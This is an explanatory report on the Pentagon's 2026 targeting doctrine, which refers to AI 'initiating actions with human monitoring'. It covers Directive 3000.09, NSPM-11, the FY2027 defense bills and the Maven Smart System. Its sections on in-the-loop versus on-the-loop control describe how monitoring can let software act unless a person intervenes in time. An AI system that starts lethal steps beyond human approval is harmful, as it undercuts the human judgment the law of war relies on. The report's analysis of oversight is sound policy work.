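# AI in the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine and the human judgment required by US policy and the law of war

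## What the Pentagon changed in its targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine is the US military's shared guidance on choosing targets and matching weapons to them. In April 2026 the Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War) approved a revised version without publishing it. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported the revision on 25 June. It refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the systems US forces use now, a human initiates the action.

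The order of those roles matters because US rules on AI in war rely heavily on human judgment. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The law of war, the US term for the rules on conduct in armed conflict, obliges the people who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish fighters from civilians, to hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to call off a strike that turns out to be a mistake. People can meet these requirements only if they are in a position to decide. Whether someone watching software take the first step is still in that position depends largely on what that step is.

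### The reporting and its gaps

Public knowledge of the new text comes from Bloomberg's story and from outlets that retold it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, retold it in some detail the next day in the Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune. His version of the key sentence is narrower than the English phrase sounds on its own. He writes that a human operator initiates each action under current procedures, and that the drafters envisage systems in which AI could start certain steps of the process under a human official's supervision. "Certain steps" could cover a great deal or very little, but it does not mean the same thing as "strikes".

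*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a September post on a software company's blog, attributes more phrases to the doctrine. According to the post, the doctrine aims to "increase the tempo of operations", admits that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", and warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The post adds that the drafters supplied no ethical guidelines to accompany the admission. These quotations are leads more than evidence, because a company blog retelling a news story two months later is a weak source for the wording of a military document. Both retellings also rest on the same Bloomberg report, so their agreement on the main point is not independent confirmation.

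The reporting supports calling the document internal, but not classified. Amoussou describes it as an internal document that the Pentagon has not officially published, and neither he nor Wondrasek calls it classified. Plenty of unclassified military guidance also stays inside the department. The Pentagon released the previous edition, dated 28 September 2018, under the Freedom of Information Act, and Wondrasek notes that it remains the only edition outsiders can read.

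Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which steps the drafters meant, whether the monitor must be able to stop the action as well as watch it, or how much time the monitor must have. They also cannot tell where in the document the sentence appears. The 2018 edition already had an appendix on targeting automation, and a remark about future systems in such an appendix would carry much less weight than a new instruction in the chapter on how to run a strike.

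### How US forces choose and strike a target

Most of what the military calls targeting happens long before anyone fires, which makes the word "actions" hard to define. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and is "considered for possible engagement or action". The phrase suggests that an action can be something other than an attack. Elsewhere, the publication tells staff to consider nonlethal means throughout an operation, including meetings with local leaders and information campaigns.

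Doctrine divides targeting into deliberate and dynamic, depending on how much time is available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. Staff build a file on each target, vet it and add it to a list. They then schedule the strike for a set time or keep it on call, with the action planned but the timing open. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are known targets that planners had not planned to strike in this round, and others are unexpected. The same general intelligence standards apply to both, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail by the time they strike it.

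Both kinds of work run through a cycle of six phases, which can overlap and repeat:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, including priorities, criteria for identifying targets, the actions that forces may take against them, and who may validate a target on the commander's behalf.
2. Staff develop targets. They study an enemy system such as an air defense network, work down from the system to its components and then to individual targets, and put the results on lists in order of priority.
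3. Analysts compare the available weapons and other capabilities with each target, and estimate both the effect and the likely harm to civilians and their property.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list of prioritized targets, and planners assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results and recommend whether to strike again.

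The commander's decision in phase four is the most visible human act in the cycle. Under the 2018 text, where a strike could kill or injure noncombatants or destroy property, the decision to authorize it, or to pass it up to a higher authority, may not be made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That sentence was written about casualty estimates, years before large language models reached military staffs, but the principle applies easily to a ranked list from a machine. Outsiders do not know whether the 2026 drafters kept the sentence, which is one of the more important gaps in their knowledge of the new doctrine.

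Within phase five, forces handle fast-moving targets through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the *find* step, they detect an object, and staff decide whether it needs quick action, can wait for the deliberate process, matches a target already on the plan, or is not a target, in which case it may go on the no-strike list. If staff cannot tell, they keep looking. In the *fix* step, forces point sensors at the object, locate it precisely, identify it and work out how long it will stay within reach. In the *track* step, they keep watching it. In the *target* step, staff choose a weapon, check applicable restrictions, make sure friendly forces are out of the way and weigh the risks, and then somebody decides whether to strike. In the *engage* step, the unit receives the order and strikes. In the *assess* step, staff report what happened and may recommend another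 attack.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly use intelligence and surveillance, while targeting and engaging mostly use labor, forces and decisions. Software could probably take over the surveillance-heavy steps first with the least controversy, because it could do much of that work before it affected the point at which a person decides.

### In the loop, or monitoring

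The "loop" in discussions of military AI is the decision process that the software runs. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who use the word interchangeably with "algorithmic decisionmaking process". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person starts or approves the action. With human monitoring, often called "human on the loop", the system starts the action, and a person watches and can stop it.

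The two designs differ in practice when the person does nothing. If an operator has six alerts on the screen and cannot decide on one of them, that action waits when a human is in the loop but goes ahead when a human is monitoring. Monitoring therefore requires the person to notice a problem and respond before the action is complete. A design with a human in the loop can tolerate a slow or distracted person, but will miss some targets as a result.

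Monitoring can involve active work. Wondrasek summarizes a War on the Rocks article in which Craig Douglas Albert says a monitor's tasks include supervising target recommendations and watching for sudden changes, such as civilians gathering around a target.

Writers and officials use "in the loop" and "on the loop" so loosely that the label alone reveals little about how much control a human has. One takeaway of *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, is that human commanders must remain "the final arbiters of lethal force", a principle the paper calls "human-on-the-loop" decision-making. On the usual definition, a commander whose approval is final would be *in* the loop. It is safer to check what a system does when no human responds than to rely on the label.

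One person can also hold both roles in a single operation. An officer might only monitor the software that steers a surveillance drone, then an hour later have to approve a strike based on what the drone detected. "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" could accurately describe the drone's search even if the strike still required a human order. Much of the alarm about the revision, and some of the reassurance, is based on the mistaken assumption that the level of human control is the same at every step from sensor to weapon.

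### What "initiates actions" could mean

The phrase admits at least four readings. They differ in how much a person must still do before a weapon fires.

| What the software starts | Example | What a person must still do before a weapon fires | Support in the reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search | Software turns a drone's camera toward a vehicle that another sensor has picked up | Confirm the identification, choose a weapon, approve the strike | Good: it fits "certain steps" and current uses of AI |
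| A target proposal | Software puts forward a new target, with options for attacking it, before anyone asks | Judge the proposal and approve the strike | Good, for the same reasons |
| Preparations for a strike | Software pairs the target with a weapon, drafts the order and alerts a unit | Approve the order | Possible, though the retellings do not describe it |
| An engagement | The weapon fires unless the monitor stops it | Nothing | Weak: the wording allows it, but officials deny that present tools work this way |

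Current practice supports the search reading. In a summary of Manson's reporting from May, GZERO Media (2026) described AI as already speeding up the "find and fix" part of the cycle, the steps that come before anyone authorizes a strike. Letting software start a search, rather than only help an analyst with one, is a modest change, and a drone that looks in the wrong place does no immediate harm. It can still lead to harm later, because software that chooses where to look also shapes which people and buildings come up for a decision, and a commander who approves every strike cannot weigh what the sensors never showed.

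Proposing targets is the area with the most activity. Three days after the Bloomberg report, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool built on software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little prompting. Amoussou connects the revision to Thunderforge, a project begun in March 2025 to bring AI into military planning. Thunderforge combines intelligence with battlefield sensor data and leaves final authority over weapons with commanders. Such a tool could "initiate" in an ordinary sense by proposing a target that no one had requested, but the strike would still need a human decision.

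The third reading deserves more attention than it gets. Once software has matched a weapon to a target and a crew is waiting, the officer who must approve the strike can formally refuse, but the circumstances push toward approval. The strike would still count as having a human in the loop. The retellings of Bloomberg's story don't indicate that the drafters meant this, but the phrase "certain steps" doesn't exclude it.

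Wondrasek, the main advocate of the engagement reading, writes that the sentence "ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger". His description is inconsistent. In one clause, the commander supervises AI-generated recommendations, which have no effect until someone acts on them. In another, the commander holds a veto "at machine speed", which makes sense only if the strike will proceed unless the commander stops it. A weapon that worked in the second way would be what Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further input, although its operators can override it. The Pentagon has a separate policy for such weapons, and a sentence in targeting doctrine would be an odd place to introduce one.

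Retired commanders also distinguish between using AI to help select targets and letting it decide to strike. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that he favors AI in target selection because it can go through far more data than people can. A retired Air Force lieutenant general interviewed for the same article said the most important question is whether humans will keep making the decision to strike or AI systems will gain the power to make life-and-death decisions themselves. On the evidence so far, the revision concerns target selection. It may also affect the decision to strike, but the reporting does not establish that.

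### A forecast or a permission

Nothing in the reporting shows that US forces gained a new permission in April. In Amoussou's account of the passage, AI *could* start certain steps in systems the drafters envisage, while the rules in force have a human start each action. The full headline of Newsquawk's *US Pentagon sees a broader role of AI for setting military targets* (2026), a news flash from the day of the Bloomberg report, ends with "in the future". Doctrine is guidance to commanders and cannot override a statute or a treaty.

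The Joint Targeting School's teaching seems to have changed little. Its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) dates from August, four months after the approval. The ten-day course keeps the phase names from the 2018 edition and the same find-to-assess sequence for fast-moving targets. No lesson has AI in its title. The school reviews its lessons quarterly or when their references change, and *Joint Targeting* is on its reference list, so a wholesale redesign of the cycle would probably have shown up in the syllabus by August. Instructors may have added material on AI under the old lesson titles.

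Even a forecast in doctrine has consequences, because schools teach from doctrine and staffs base their procedures on it. Amoussou expects the changes to guide the gradual introduction of AI into operational procedures. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* described a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to give stable long-term funding to Maven Smart System, a digital mission-control platform already used in every regional command.

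The idea predates the revision. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop "for every autonomous decision", though someone would always be accountable. At the same symposium, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer told reporters that the department was moving from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions, which is very close to the 2026 sentence. The Joint Staff appears to have put into doctrine a direction that officials had already described in public, so the sentence is less surprising and harder to dismiss as a drafter's stray remark.

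### What officials have said

A representative of the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff that serves the Joint Chiefs, told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from military operations and advances in AI. That is consistent with the gap between editions. The 2018 edition replaced one from January 2013, and the new one followed seven and a half years later. The long preparation makes it less likely that someone rushed the AI passage through in response to recent events.

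A Defense Department official gave the firmest assurance, telling Bloomberg that the AI tools the Pentagon uses do not autonomously select and strike targets. According to Amoussou's account of the statement, military officials still decide on the use of force and keep control of each engagement. This is good evidence against the engagement reading for tools now in service, but the disputed sentence is about the future. The official's words also rule out only tools that both select and strike targets autonomously. They are consistent with a tool that selects targets by itself and leaves the strike to a person, or one that starts every step up to the final order.

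In May, after the doctrine was approved but before the public knew of the approval, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, discussed AI at a conference in Tampa. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quotes him as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into "the delivery of lethality". He could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, but he said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Bradley was not commenting on the doctrine, so his remarks cannot settle what its drafters meant. They do show that a serving commander considers target selection by AI a real prospect, on a condition that no one has yet shown how to meet.

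Asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official told AP that the department was focusing on "functional battlefield tools" that help troops come up with and identify targets faster, which speeds up strikes. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at Bradley's own command, said AI was meant to enhance operator judgment, not replace it. The military has described its AI both as an office aid and as a help in finding targets, and Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought both descriptions were true. In her view, human operators still make the crucial decisions, and AI lets them do so faster and on a larger scale.

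Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shown less interest in the human's role. In January he told SpaceX employees that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and that he wanted systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". By that standard, software may start any step that is lawful. The department can rewrite its own policies on which steps software may start much more easily than it can change the law.

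## Which rules bind US forces and who can change them

An officer who approves a strike must follow rules from several sources, ranked by authority. International law and federal statutes rank highest. The president's orders, the Pentagon's directives and the rules of engagement for the particular operation come next, and joint doctrine comes last. A lower rule is often stricter than a higher one, but it cannot allow something the higher one forbids.

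| Source | Who makes it | Who can change or waive it | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | The member states can amend it. A state can withdraw, but cannot excuse itself while it remains a member | Claims by other states; prosecution if the breach is a war crime |
| Customary international law | States, through practices they regard as legally required | No single government | The same as for a treaty |
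| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress. The president can waive it only where the text provides for a waiver | Prosecution or court-martial for some breaches; for others, hearings and lost funding |
| Presidential order | The president | The president, at any time | Discipline or dismissal within the executive branch |
| Department directive | The defense secretary or the deputy secretary | The same officials, within the law and the president's orders | A halted program or discipline; a court-martial in some cases |
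| Rules of engagement | The defense secretary, with additions by commanders | Whoever issued the rule, or a superior | A court-martial for disobeying an order |
| Joint doctrine | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The chairman. Commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances | Usually no more than a superior's criticism |

The Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes supreme law. If Congress passes a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, US courts apply the statute, but the United States is still responsible to the other parties for breaking the treaty. Withdrawal from the 1949 Geneva Conventions takes effect after a year, and a country that withdraws while at war must follow them until there is peace.

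The United States signed but never ratified Additional Protocol I of 1977, the most detailed treaty on attacks, so the protocol does not bind it as a treaty. Many of the protocol's rules still bind US forces as customary law, which develops from practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. No one can repeal customary law, because it was never enacted. Governments disagree about what it contains, and the US disputes that some of the protocol's rules have become customary.

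Congress sets many of its rules for the Pentagon in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Presidents of both parties have objected that certain limits on military operations intrude on their power as commander in chief, and courts have rarely settled these disputes. Still, a statute is the only domestic rule that a president and a defense secretary cannot change on their own.

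Rules of engagement set when and how forces may use force in a given operation. They rank low in the table, but they are probably the rules a drone operator knows best, because they turn law and policy into orders. They can be much stricter than the law. For instance, a commander may require a general's approval for any strike near a mosque, even one the law of war would permit a captain to order.

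### Why doctrine cannot authorize a forbidden strike

A command could not rely on the April sentence about AI initiating actions as permission to use software that fires on approaching vehicles unless an operator stops it. If the system falls within Directive 3000.09, it must go through that directive's review, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs cannot waive the defense secretary's directives by approving a doctrine publication. If a strike by the system would break the law of war, neither the chairman nor the secretary can make it lawful.

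The same order of authority limits how much protection doctrine can give. The chairman could at any time drop the 2018 edition's rule against basing strike decisions "solely" on numbers, but the obligation to weigh civilian harm would remain because it comes from the law of war.

A defense secretary can loosen, tighten or cancel Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress, because the directive rests on the authority over the department that federal law gives the secretary. Deputy secretaries of defense signed both the 2012 and 2023 editions. If the secretary signed a new directive exempting a command's software from review, its planners could use the software unreviewed and still comply with department policy.

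In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act added an annual report, due through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The notification requirement gives the committees a chance to object only after a change is in force, and it does not require the secretary to notify the public.

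### NSPM-11 and the order to update the directive

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, about two months after the Pentagon approved the new doctrine. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update, and it requires a review of the directive every year after that.

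Trump's policy has four pillars:

- *Adoption* means speeding up the use of AI, removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay.
- *Adaptation* means using commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and building or customizing systems where commercial products will not do.
- *Assurance* means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate in accordance with law and policy. It also means that no company may be able to switch off or degrade a system that troops depend on.
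- *Accountability* means that agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads answer for those obligations.

The memorandum's fourth pillar is narrower than its name suggests. Commanders are to remain "responsible and accountable" for the civil liberties and privacy obligations set out in the same paragraph. The paragraph does not cover a strike on the wrong building. Responsibility for such a strike comes from the law of war and military law, which the memorandum does not change.

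The most important words for targeting are in the definition of "controllability", which is "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". This is close to a definition of human monitoring. Both a system that waits for a person's approval and one that acts without approval while a person watches could satisfy it. The definition also doesn't specify when the correction must happen, so it covers both an operator stopping a missile in flight and an engineer fixing the software after the missile has hit a clinic.

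The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". In it, Trump told the secretary to update the directive so that the military adopts AI systems deliberately and they "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which keeps people in authority over the machines. But a commander can have authority over a system without making each decision it carries out, and the directive's current standard is about judgment over the use of force. The memorandum neither requires nor rules out a new edition that uses the chain-of-command language and drops "human judgment", a change that would make the standard easier for a monitored system to meet.

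Trump's order could affect more than the directive. After the new guidance is issued, the defense secretary must bring "all relevant policies and guidance" into line with the memorandum and review them every year. That seems to include joint targeting doctrine, so the April edition may be replaced sooner than the previous one was. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

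Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance with one sentence in NSPM-11. President Biden had signed the earlier memorandum in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, so it lasted about 20 months. Its accompanying framework had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions on using nuclear weapons. A later president could rescind NSPM-11 the same way. No one can enforce NSPM-11 in court, because its final section states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

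### Whether the update has come out

The deadline passed on 3 September, and three months later there is no public sign of a new edition of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have missed the date, or it may have issued the update internally, as it did with the doctrine. If the secretary signed a change by the deadline, the defense committees should have received notice by early October.

Senators had trouble learning what the drafters were considering. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what was going into the update and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. For now, outsiders can test a system only against the January 2023 edition.

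A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this. It sets out how the department may approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, and its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The official may have meant only that people are involved somewhere. The wording matters because a drafter who understood "in the loop" that way could move a system from human approval to human monitoring and sincerely report that nothing had changed.

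### The January 2026 strategy memo

The human judgment requirement is set by a directive, so it stays in force unless the defense secretary amends, cancels or waives that directive. The AI strategy memo that Hegseth issued in January 2026 did none of these. It sets priorities and does not mention the requirement. Human Rights Watch has claimed that the Pentagon had already dropped the requirement in that memo, which is wrong as a statement about the rules in force.

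Later events support the same conclusion. In June the president ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which would be odd if its central standard had lapsed five months earlier. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's summer issue, described the human judgment requirement as already established in the directive. The official who spoke to NOTUS also cited the directive as current policy.

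Human Rights Watch has a better case about the direction of policy. Hegseth's memo encouraged the services to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as NOTUS reported. It also called for contracts that permit any lawful use of the AI the department buys, and it set up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute, including those in directives. Directive 3000.09 has its own, narrower waiver procedure, and it is unclear whether the board could bypass it. The memo left the directive's standard in force but created pressure to get around it, and may have created a way to do so.

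### Limits that suppliers write into contracts

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried to set its own limits on military use by seeking assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply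 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

NSPM-11 turns the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of a system that troops depend on. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless an agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. A supplier can still decline to sell, but it is unlikely to keep a human in the loop through its terms of use. Even a successful contract limit would have applied only to one company's product and lapsed when the Pentagon changed vendors.

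### The House and Senate bills

Congress could set the rules by statute, and both chambers have drafted provisions for the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power to make policy. The House provision would regulate more kinds of software but set no standard for them, while the Senate provision would write the existing standard into law and add some detail.

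The House wording began in a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. It would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The text lists planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommendations to engage, which together make up a large part of the targeting cycle.

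Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The Pentagon used AI decision support heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran, he said, and the provision would require some governance of those tools too. In a conventional process, many planners with different kinds of expertise check one another. Clark worries that AI may take the same factors into account, but in a way nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

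If the House language became law, it would probably cover software that proposes targets unprompted or prepares a strike for approval, two of the likelier meanings of "AI initiates actions". Whether a tool counts as a weapon would then matter much less. But the provision would require the Pentagon to write rules and let it decide what they contained. Guidelines that permitted human monitoring at every step could satisfy it. The published wording is also the committee's, and the provision may have changed since. The House had up to 320 floor amendments to consider when it took up the bill.

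The Senate Armed Services Committee took its language on human judgment largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted that text into the draft. The Arms Control Association reports that the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had pressed for similar protection. The committee also adopted substantial parts of his bill. According to NOTUS, the Senate text would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

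NOTUS found that the Senate bill does not detail what the human judgment would look like, but the Arms Control Association points to another part of the text, a list of features meant to elaborate the principle. Under that list, human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

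The list sets requirements for the equipment. It does not specify what the person must know before a strike goes ahead, how long that person must have to decide, or how far they may rely on the software's recommendation. A system that starts an engagement by itself could meet every requirement, provided an operator can watch it and stop it. The records would still be useful, because investigators of a bad strike could find out why the software picked the target.

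Other parts of the Senate framework would be harder for the Pentagon to satisfy on paper:

- The directive's existing review of autonomous weapons would become law, so the secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new edition.
- The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
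- The department would keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- Nobody could use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI in nuclear *targeting* did not make it in.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

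Neither version is law, and enactment was still uncertain in mid-November. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a procedure that attached a contested voter eligibility measure to it. The Senate committee had approved its own bill by 18 to 9 in June, but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to begin debate on 27 July but does not show that the bill passed.

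In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the committee's text, the only other version then available. A month later, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on a fight over an unrelated provision. On 16 November, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026) said Republicans had only a couple of weeks to pass what they could before losing power to an incoming Democratic majority.

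Since fiscal year 1977, Congress has finished the defense bill an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, which this year would have been mid-November, so delay alone is weak evidence that the bill will fail. If this Congress ends in early January without enacting a bill, both texts lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

### The case for policy and the case for statute

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, gives the main argument for leaving the rules to the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after officials write it, and that the US has to be able to respond to what its adversaries bring to the battlefield. A secretary can revise a directive within months, while Congress needs a majority in both chambers, usually waits for the annual defense bill, and may not revisit a provision for years.

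Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, worries about the same lag but reaches a different conclusion. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He thinks the hard part would be loosening the restrictions in time as the tools improve.

Disagreement over definitions is another reason for Congress to be cautious. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If Congress wrote a disputed definition into law, the dispute would continue and the definition would be harder to correct.

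Gallego favors a statute because he fears that the department will put new policy into effect before anyone has thought through the consequences. He also fears that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the Senate provisions, says that current law is not keeping up and that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urged lawmakers to put strong limits in this year's bill.

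Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition of the directive as a Pentagon official under Biden, accepts part of each argument. He told NOTUS that his team drafted the text to adapt to new technology. He is less worried about a further update than some senators are, because he expects the military to insist on weapons that work. But he thinks Congress could make a difference by passing a law that enshrines "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

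His division of labor answers much of what Rounds says. Test methods and technical definitions go out of date, and the Pentagon is better placed to revise them. But whether a person must decide to use force does not depend on which model the military buys. His confidence that the military will want reliable weapons is a weaker answer to Gallego, because a perfectly reliable weapon can still carry out a strike that no human considered.

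A statute would also need better wording than either chamber has produced. The Senate text would stop a defense secretary from deleting "appropriate levels of human judgment", but officials would still decide what is appropriate. Lawmakers would have to either bar systems from engaging until a person approves each strike or, if they only want a person to be able to intervene, specify how much warning that person gets.

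## What AI does at each step of US targeting

US forces use AI at almost every step between spotting an object and reviewing the damage from a strike on it. Much of it runs inside the Maven Smart System, a digital map of the battlefield on which staff can examine a target, pick a weapon and send the order. People still act at several points, but their tasks differ greatly, from checking a label on a video frame to approving a strike.

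Most public detail about Maven comes from Bloomberg reporter Manson, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in early 2026. Much of the rest comes from officials' speeches and demonstrations, which naturally show the system working well. The project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, as Lawfare noted in a review of Manson's book.

### How Maven became the main targeting system

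The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. In one case, five people watched a screen all day and still missed a good deal, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted what she calls a "Google Earth for war", a map where an operator could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. Google first worked on the project but declined to renew its contract after employees protested. Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which built the map that became the Maven Smart System.

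Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. In another interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says her reporting shows that it was intended for targeting.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that by 2022 the corps could do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). AI may account for only part of this reduction. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Maven's first director, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, that it is "a fair question" how much of what Maven does is AI and how much is ordinary software that organizes and matches data.

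Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026, every combatant command had licenses for it. Each of these headquarters runs US operations in a region or a field such as special operations. Feinberg's March 2026 memo secured Maven's funding by making it a program of record, which has its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government reported that the memo tied this to a larger goal of linking sensors directly with the units that shoot.

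The system now uses two kinds of AI. Image recognition, also called computer vision, assigns labels such as "truck" to patterns in pictures. Language models process and produce text, so they can summarize reports, sort lists and draft plans. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the addition of Anthropic's Claude to late 2024. After the Pentagon barred Anthropic, it recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over that role. The language models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision. Manson told Bateman that they do not find the targets in imagery.

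### Detecting objects in imagery

An image-recognition algorithm examines satellite pictures or individual frames of drone video and marks anything that resembles the objects in its training data, without anyone having to request a search for a particular vehicle. An imagery analyst sees each mark as a box or colored blob on the screen and decides whether the label is right and whether the object deserves more attention.

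Developers trained the first algorithms on ordinary photographs, including pictures of weddings, and the algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, as Manson recounts in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). When the team tried them in Somalia, the boxes they drew around objects flickered, because an algorithm might recognize an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The team then sent an experienced drone analyst to work alongside the analysts and adjust the software, and eventually an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

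Detection can also protect civilians. Once, when US forces were about to strike, a farmer walked across the field. The algorithm detected him very quickly, while the humans took about 40 seconds to notice him and called off the strike in time.

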